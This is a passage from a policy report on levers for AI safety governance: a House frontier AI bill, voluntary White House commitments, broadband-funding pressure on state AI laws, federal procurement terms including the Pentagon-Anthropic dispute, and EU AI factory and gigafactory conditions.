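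The bill would also interfere with California's latest plans. The state probably could not require developers to hire verifiers, so the bill, which provides no public compute, could eliminate the proposed surcharge, CalCompute's most promising source of money. California's proposed power to order shutdowns is not among the three areas, so it is less clear whether the bill would block it.

The later version dropped all the research money, including NAIRR, the scholarships and the prizes, along with the authorisation for CAISI. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, including the licensing system for verifiers, without the dedicated money that the June draft had authorised. These cuts are a problem for anyone who supported that draft mainly to build federal expertise.

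Separating the duties from the rest made the bill easier to explain and perhaps easier to pass, but gave universities and colleges less reason to lobby for it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass". Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the licensing system because verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more guarded.

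The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before that Congress ends in January 2027. The June draft was a text for comment and had no bill number.

### Voluntary promises to the White House

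The Trump administration has mostly preferred agreements that don't need a vote in Congress. Shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the President signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which developers share models with the government before release. The National Security Agency leads the work, which focuses on the models' hacking abilities.

On 29 September the President and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines that surpass humans, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

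In early December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may spend their first month without an agreed standard.

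The companies promised to hire auditors within three months of the signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give existing developers a year from enactment. But a company that missed the earlier deadline would be breaking a promise, while one that missed the bill's deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The accord also could not include the main benefits in the two House texts, because a president cannot displace state laws or authorise new research spending by signing an agreement with companies. The signatories may have hoped for goodwill in Washington or a lighter law later, but they remain subject to California's SB 53.

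## Can public money be used to prevent safety rules?

A government can also offer money on condition that the recipient does not regulate. Republicans in Congress tried this with state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. President Trump revived the idea by executive order that December, using broadband grants that the states were already expecting. Since then, the Commerce Department does not appear to have withheld any state's money over an AI law, but legislators in several states have dropped or weakened bills for fear that it might.

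### The ten-year pause

The version that the House passed in 2025 barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted AI, with no financial condition. After a backlash from the states, senators tied the pause to federal broadband funding, according to PolitiFact. This also gave the pause a connection to the federal budget, which Senate rules require of anything in a budget reconciliation bill.

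The funding came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect homes that lacked fast internet. The final drafts would have added $500 million. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), only states that took a share of the new money would have risked their broadband funding by regulating AI. An equal split among the 56 states and territories would have given each about $9 million, so a state that valued its AI laws could have declined the money at little cost.

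Senators rejected even this milder version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to negotiate a five-year pause with Ted Cruz of Texas. When the talks failed, she and three colleagues from both parties proposed deleting the pause, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) noted that the pause had been the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

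The 99 senators who voted to delete the pause did not all want to leave AI to the states. Blackburn has since drafted a bill that would override conflicting state laws, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who joined her in deleting the pause, also supports a uniform federal standard (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

### The December 2025 order

A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so Trump's order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told federal agencies to pressure the states. The Justice Department would sue them. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, and states with listed laws would lose "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies would check whether they could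 withhold discretionary grants. Bullock estimates that these grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year.

Non-deployment money is the part of a state's allocation not spent on building networks. States had planned to spend some of it on digital literacy and devices. The pool grew to about $21 billion after June 2025, when the Commerce Department made states favour the cheapest bids, including those from satellite companies. That is 42 times the new money in the Senate's final drafts. It came from allocations the department had announced in 2023, so a state could no longer avoid the condition by turning down extra money.

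A leaked draft of the order criticised both California's SB 53 and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but the signed version criticised only the Colorado law. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that officials would target SB 53.

Trump's stated reason was that a "patchwork" of state rules would hold back American AI. The concern is reasonable because developers usually sell the same model across the country, so one large state can in effect set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. According to S&P Global, two members of Congress complained that New York's frontier law had made the state a "de facto national regulator". S&P Global also reports that states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before. States can also get things wrong. Colorado's governor, a Democrat, signed his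 state's AI law and later supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

The argument is weaker for frontier safety, because the state laws on transparency are nearly identical. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that most state AI laws either do little or place no duties on the companies that build or use AI models. The argument also supports a national standard from Congress better than it supports withholding grants. The Great American AI Act would have put federal rules in place of the state rules it removed, whereas the broadband condition would only remove state rules.

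### Still no list

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline. By 22 June it had published neither the list of laws nor the notice setting out the condition, Jung reported. On 30 September six senators from both parties were still pressing for guidance on how states could use the non-deployment money (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

States without AI laws were therefore waiting too, so it is hard to call the delay a punishment. In September the department released part of the pool to connect homes that earlier rounds had missed. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* cites an early estimate that this could take $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion subject to the condition, since the order makes states ineligible only for non-deployment money.

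No court appears to have ruled on the condition, and states have little to challenge until the department publishes it. The nearest precedent is a November 2025 ruling on transport grants. The Department of Transportation had required recipients to help enforce immigration law, and a federal court in Rhode Island found that it had exceeded its authority and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending. The administration has had more success with lawsuits. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its discrimination law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked the law three days later.

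A dispute over internet rules suggests how a large state might respond to a subsidy that limits its power to regulate. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the administration offered California $1.42 billion in BEAD money on terms that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. Two commentators quoted by Bullock had argued that rich states could afford to turn down broadband money and keep enforcing their technology laws. California accepted the grant but said it still wanted to enforce rules such as net neutrality, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

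### What happened to the state bills

The clearest evidence that the threat worked comes from Louisiana. Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator, dropped a bill on insurers' use of AI after learning it could cost the state its broadband money. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew two bills, one to protect musicians from AI imitations and one to make employers disclose automation. "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Six months later the states were still waiting for guidance on that money.

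In Missouri, fear of losing broadband money delayed an AI bill but may not have killed it. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, wanted a person or organisation always to be liable for harm caused by AI. Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports that another Republican read Trump's whole order aloud during the debate, and that rural senators warned the state could lose almost $900 million in broadband funds. Nicola began rewriting the bill after a White House official told him it was too broad and some of its penalties were too steep, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

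The Missouri Senate nevertheless passed the bill on 6 May, and a House committee rejected it six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. Leader Publications quoted an opponent from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, who objected to the bill's breadth and many unrelated requirements. One House member had earlier warned about the $900 million, but there is no good evidence that the money decided the committee's vote.

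The evidence that the order held back legislation in Virginia is strong for one bill and weaker for the others. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the technology committee in the House of Delegates, had proposed a way to certify trusted AI providers. WHRO (2026) reported that he turned the bill into a study because of the order and said $1.48 billion was at stake. That is roughly the state's entire BEAD allocation, including money for construction. Cardinal News (2026) put the amount at risk at just over $800 million. Without a notice from the Commerce Department, legislators had to guess how much they might lose, and Hayes seems to have guessed high. Other bills also stalled, including one on chatbots and children. Cardinal News called them "apparent victims" of the order, which is weaker evidence than a sponsor's own explanation.

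There is good evidence that the White House pressed for changes to a Tennessee AI safety bill, but little that ties the pressure to public money. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, had proposed safety and transparency duties much like California's. On 7 April he told a committee that the White House had phoned that morning and that he was amending the bill at its suggestion. He said it would no longer regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported his remarks, does not mention broadband. The trade association NetChoice (2026) had submitted testimony against the bill a day earlier, so industry lobbying may have contributed. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* lists a bill of the same name as dead from 24 April.

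Similarly, a Republican bill in Nebraska began as a transparency law for AI developers but covered only chatbots after White House officials contacted legislators. Tennessee and Nebraska are the most important cases for frontier safety, but the evidence that broadband funding had an influence is weakest there. The bills that legislators openly gave up to protect the funding dealt with insurance, music, workplace automation and certification.

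Legislators in other states went ahead after the order, passing Illinois's audit law in July and California's verification law in September. The threat seems to have mattered most where rural broadband was a priority and legislators did not want a fight with the White House.

### Would the condition be legal?

Two Supreme Court cases set the main limits on how Congress can use funding to influence state policy. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it stopped Congress from threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the health programme. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, applies the tests from these cases to broadband funding.

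| Test | How it applies to the broadband condition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The spending serves the general welfare | Courts defer to Congress on this, and promoting AI plausibly qualifies | Met |
| States can tell from the statute what they are agreeing to | The BEAD statute never mentions AI | Doubtful |
| The condition relates to the programme's purpose | Only if state AI laws reduce demand for fast internet | Disputed |
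| The condition does not breach another part of the Constitution | No obvious breach, but the final terms are unpublished | Probably met |
| The pressure does not amount to compulsion | The most exposed states would lose 2 to 3 per cent of a year's budget, once | Probably met |

The budget figures weaken the case against the order on the last test, coercion. McGrail estimates that West Virginia could lose 2.8 per cent of its $20.4 billion budget, or about $570 million, whereas the threat in the Medicaid case covered more than 10 per cent of a state's budget. Bullock still thinks the broadband condition is arguably coercive. McGrail's view is more convincing, partly because it goes against his interests as an employee of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group.

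The BEAD statute gives the states a better argument. Congress fixed each state's share by a formula based on how many places lacked broadband. The Commerce Department may judge whether a state's spending plan is in the public interest. If a state fails to use its money, the department must redistribute it by the same formula. McGrail reads this as a power to review spending plans, which would not extend to a state's other laws.

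The administration argues that AI increases demand for fast networks, so laws that burden AI make those networks less valuable. By that logic, the department could also punish states for regulating cryptocurrency. Courts generally expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power this large or attaches new conditions to state grants.

A state with the better argument might still not get the money. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies and told the courts to uphold them unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could reply that this protects only decisions the department had the power to make, but courts rarely accept that kind of argument. Bullock points out that the prospect of years of delay could discourage a state from regulating even if it would eventually win.

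The Senate's 2025 drafts would have been much safer legally, because Congress would have stated the condition itself and states could have refused the new money. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so another attempt looks unlikely soon.

### What states could still do with their own money

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws. Section 8 of the order barred the draft from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on a state's own purchasing and use of AI, or on computing and data-centre infrastructure (except generally applicable permitting reforms). A state could therefore still build a public computing cluster, decide who used it and require safety tests from companies that sold AI to its agencies.

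In California's package, CalCompute would fall under the exemption for computing infrastructure, but SB 53's duties on developers would not. The proposed surcharge on verification fees would be harder to classify, because it would fund exempt infrastructure by charging companies for meeting a safety duty that is not exempt.

These exemptions limit only what the President's advisers could propose to Congress. They do not apply to the lawsuits or the grant conditions, as Bullock notes of the child safety exemption. The Commerce Department could still list a state's purchasing rules as onerous and try to withhold broadband money because of them.

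## Can government purchasing make AI developers safer?

A government can attach safety terms to the AI it buys without a new law, and states would keep this power under the federal preemption proposals. But the buyer chooses the terms, and in 2026 American federal agencies mostly asked for political neutrality, data security and freedom to use models as they saw fit. In the most important case, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use and shut the company out of defence work when Anthropic refused.

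### From eligibility to termination

Eligibility rules determine who may sell to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In June 2025, officials separately authorised Claude to handle sensitive unclassified data.

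A buyer can also test a product before committing to it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. Contract terms set out how the agency may use the model, what the seller must disclose and what counts as a breach. If the seller breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract, although doing so also burdens the agency. When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude, it gave its offices 180 days to remove the model.

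A condition can apply to a product, as the data authorisation did, or to the whole company, as the top-secret clearance did. This matters because developers sell different versions to different customers. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them. The commercial version can intervene, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic arranged more suitable access. An agency that tests only its own version therefore learns little about the one the public uses.

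A condition on the whole company would cover both versions, but a developer could then lose a contract for harmless office software because of a dangerous model that the agency never wanted to buy.

### A proposal to require safety reviews

On 11 May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked President Trump to make federal contracts depend on a safety review. Its president, Brad Carson, set out the plan in *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). To qualify for contracts, a developer would have to complete an official evaluation before releasing a model and receive a "greenlight".

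The review would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Officials would count affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid review by splitting into smaller companies. They would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggested that they also consider other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or undermine human oversight.

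Carson defined the rule by developer because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the compute it can use, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon become obsolete. He did not specify whether a developer with one failed model would lose all its federal contracts or only those involving that model. Losing all of them would be a much stronger threat, but an agency that relied on the developer's other products would find it much harder to carry out.

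CAISI would at least advise on the technical work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for reliable, systematic testing. Spending the whole budget on tokens would cover about 37 investigations like METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack and leave nothing to pay staff.

The government would also be reviewing the same developers it buys from. Carson wanted reviewers to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. He also recommended publishing the methods and findings, and letting the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, audit the process.

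The plan's appeal is that the President could start it without Congress. Like any conditional benefit, though, it would bind only developers that wanted the contracts. As a partial answer, Carson proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report on cyber and weapons risks. He also asked for a permanent law. The group later went further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls for mandatory standards set by the government and penalties that do not depend on "political whims".

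The White House chose a weaker approach, the voluntary model-sharing programme that it set up within weeks.

### What federal buyers ask for instead

The broadest federal rule on buying language models is mainly about bias. The White House budget office's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require in their contracts that models follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that violate these principles. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

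Some of the paperwork could still help with safety. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies must ask for a seller's acceptable use policy and for its model or system cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. Agencies may also ask about training and evaluations. An alert official could spot a dangerous model in these documents, but the memo sets no level of danger that would rule out a purchase. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, also criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

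Other federal contract terms could make models less restricted. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, drafted a similar clause, and its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) instructed GSA officials to insert it in AI contracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the clause would override sellers' safety policies by giving the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose.

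In June, GSA softened its clause by dropping that licence and giving sellers a chance to fix problems before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The revised clause mostly covered protecting government data, and it was still only a proposal in late July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

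| Rule or proposal | Status | Main aim | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | Expires in December 2027 | Accuracy and political neutrality | Sellers disclose use policies and model documents |
| Pentagon instruction | Issued in January 2026 | Freedom to use models for any lawful purpose | Removes sellers' own limits |
| GSA's revised clause | Proposed in June 2026 | Protecting government data | Little direct effect on dangerous abilities |
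| Clearances and cloud authorisations | In use | Protecting secrets and government systems | Better security, but no limit on dangerous abilities |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's condition | Proposed in May 2026 | Keeping dangerous models off the market | Developers must pass a review to win contracts |

### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The company had already relaxed its rules for military customers to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human making the decision.

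In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The first argument is about safety in the narrow sense, the risk of a product failing at a dangerous task. The second is about civil liberties and would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

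The Pentagon's strongest argument was that elected officials and the laws they pass already govern military operations. Hegseth did not want a private company to hold a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly be expected to wait for a supplier's approval.

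Michael also made a weaker argument, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a conflict or hide biases in it. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so its limits were only written terms. The government later conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivery, which any developer could do.

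On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours.

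Hegseth's order went far beyond the product the Pentagon was buying. Read literally, it barred a shipbuilder with a navy contract from using Claude for its payroll. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises the much narrower account that government lawyers gave in court. They said contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and that the supply chain risk label would not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

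### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The statute before her covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

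Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. In her view, it could choose another supplier but could not impose broad penalties on a company that had criticised it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does and ignored its motives. It interpreted "deny", one of the harms listed in the law, as simply declining to grant or allow something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

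CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, has an interest in a narrow reading, but its concern is justified. Under the September ruling, a developer that insists on an enforceable safety limit may give the Pentagon legal grounds to exclude it. An agency that simply preferred a less restricted product could have bought one without calling the first supplier a security threat, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

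On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the September ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling protects its business with most of the other agencies.

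### How much is a government contract worth to a developer?

A buyer's leverage depends partly on how much of the seller's revenue it provides. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its revenue were the same size, the contract would provide:

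$100 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.25 per cent of revenue

Spending is only a rough substitute for revenue, because a fast-growing company may spend far more than it earns. But even if Anthropic's revenue were only half of $40 billion, the Pentagon agreement would provide just 0.5 per cent of it. Other agencies buy Claude too, but federal purchases would have to reach $4 billion a year, 40 times the Pentagon agreement, to make up a tenth of $40 billion. The same agreement would matter far more to a smaller developer. It would provide 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in revenue, the point at which California's heavier duties begin.

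Direct sales understate the government's influence, because many private companies also want federal work. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses in a lawsuit, but it did see early effects. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

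This is good evidence that private buyers react when the government blacklists a developer, but weaker evidence that they would copy the government's safety requirements. A bank might well ask for the same safety review if CAISI had already done it, since the bank would benefit without paying for the tests. But buyers would find a requirement less attractive if it made the model slower or more likely to refuse requests.

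Contract terms can also reach a contractor's suppliers. GSA's March draft made contractors responsible for the companies that provided their AI. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to certify that its AI provider followed the rules, even though it uses the provider's model under standard terms it cannot negotiate. A large developer might change its terms to keep many such customers, but one small firm has little power to force a change.

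The government's leverage also depends on how easily each side can do without the other. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the OpenAI deal supported his claim. Yet he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. A buyer that needs the best model will find it hard to reject that model for failing a safety review.

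A government can also put pressure on a supplier outside the contract. The federal government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. A developer negotiating a government contract has to consider these other powers. That could make a safety condition more effective, but it also helps an official who wants the developer to remove its precautions.

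Even with this leverage, the Pentagon did not get Anthropic to give up its last two limits. The company could afford to lose the business and accepted the loss. Other developers, especially smaller ones, may respond differently. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

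### California's half-price Claude

California expanded its purchases from Anthropic while the federal government was trying to reduce its own. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced the deal on 29 June. It gives state agencies Claude at half price per user, with free training for staff. Local governments can also use the deal, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

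It is unclear whether the contract includes safety terms, but there is some reason to expect them, because in March California's governor, Newsom, had ordered agencies to strengthen the safeguards in their generative AI contracts. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Tightens AI Contract Rules Over Safety Fears*, reports that Newsom was concerned about free speech, voting rights and mass surveillance. He and Anthropic both wanted limits on surveillance, so a clause about it would have been easy to agree on but would have changed little about how Anthropic builds its models.

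The state was more open about its aims on cost. In *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (California Department of Technology, 2026), the department's director, Chris Given, described using the state's purchasing power to get new tools quickly and "for the best price". Employees can use Claude to summarise documents and automate routine office work, which carries much less risk than the military uses at issue in the Pentagon dispute. A requirement for outside testing of Anthropic's most capable models would have applied to much more than those tasks, and the company might have wanted a higher price in return.

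## What do governments outside the United States ask in return for AI subsidies?

The European Union, Britain, Canada, South Korea and China all put public money into AI computing or research, and several of them also regulate AI. Most of these programmes require recipients to do little or nothing about safety that they would not otherwise have to do. The EU asks for quite a lot in return for its largest subsidies, but its conditions mainly concern European control and the screening of users. Britain's grants have the clearest link to safety because they pay people to do safety research.

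### Europe's rules apply with or without the money

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer must normally test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

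None of this depends on a subsidy. An American developer that sells its models in Europe has to comply even if it never uses a European supercomputer.

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models kept their original start date of August 2025.

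A condition on public computing time could have covered part of the delay. Without one, a start-up that gets free computing time in December 2026 to build a hiring tool could be selling it by summer 2027, months before the high-risk duties begin.

### A test for "trustworthy and ethical" AI

The EU's AI factories are public centres built around supercomputers, where researchers and companies can train models and get technical help. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC JU, buys and runs the machines for the EU and the participating countries. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports 19 factories in 16 countries and €2.6 billion of investment.

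The law behind the factories, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024), limits computing time to proposals to develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. A company whose project failed this test might still be free to build its model elsewhere, but without public funding.

The test's requirements are unclear because the regulation does not define "trustworthy" or "ethical" and leaves the detailed access conditions to EuroHPC JU's governing board. In EU policy, trustworthy AI usually includes technical robustness and safety, along with privacy, fairness and human oversight. An assessor could therefore ask an applicant for safety tests, or could accept a one-paragraph statement of intent.

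Judging by the published criteria, safety seems to get little separate attention. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) announces a focus on ethical AI, but reviewers score proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Successful applicants should get access within a month of the cut-off date, which leaves little time to examine what a proposed model might be able to do.

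Users' obligations after that are light. EuroHPC JU generally requires them to acknowledge the computing time in publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report at the end. None of these general obligations requires testing models for dangerous abilities, though individual calls can add other conditions. The general obligations are also milder than the promise to publish results that Nagar and Eaves describe for companies using the wider EuroHPC network.

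The requirement to propose "trustworthy and ethical" AI may matter most to universities. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so a research group at an AI factory may have no duties under the Act. The requirement could then be the main safety rule the group faces, which makes its vague wording more of a problem.

The European Commission used similar language in a 2024 funding challenge aimed mainly at small companies developing AI models. Applicants had to show "a genuine commitment" to "European-Value driven" AI, which the Commission expected to give them a competitive advantage and make later investment in them less risky. If the Commission was right, companies had a commercial reason to make the commitment without a subsidy. Even if it was wrong, the commitment required almost nothing of them unless the Commission checked what they did afterwards.

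### What gigafactory operators must promise

The EU's next project is much larger. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are data centres big enough to train and run very large models. Bids for the three largest sites closed on 3 December. Bids for the other four are due by 4 February 2027, because EuroHPC JU extended the deadline to give national governments time to finish their budget procedures. The sites should start operating within 18 months of selection.

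| For each site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips in the first phase (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) puts the possible public total at €10 billion, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 onwards that member states have yet to agree. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

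At full size, the seven sites would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is 120 times the capacity of NAIRR, the American programme for researchers, but well below Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Google DeepMind alone at the end of 2025.

EuroHPC JU and national governments would provide the public money by committing to buy computing time from the operators over several years, which they would then pass on to users. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps the EU's share at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Public bodies and small companies working on innovation would get their computing time free.

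In return, operators accept conditions that an ordinary data centre would not face. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires the lead organisation to be under European control. Operators must keep their core data in the EU and have qualified staff there run the critical services. Operators whose customers do sensitive work, such as research with both civilian and military uses, need stronger physical and digital security. These precautions could make it harder to steal a model's weights, although their main purpose is to prevent foreign governments and companies from gaining control or access.

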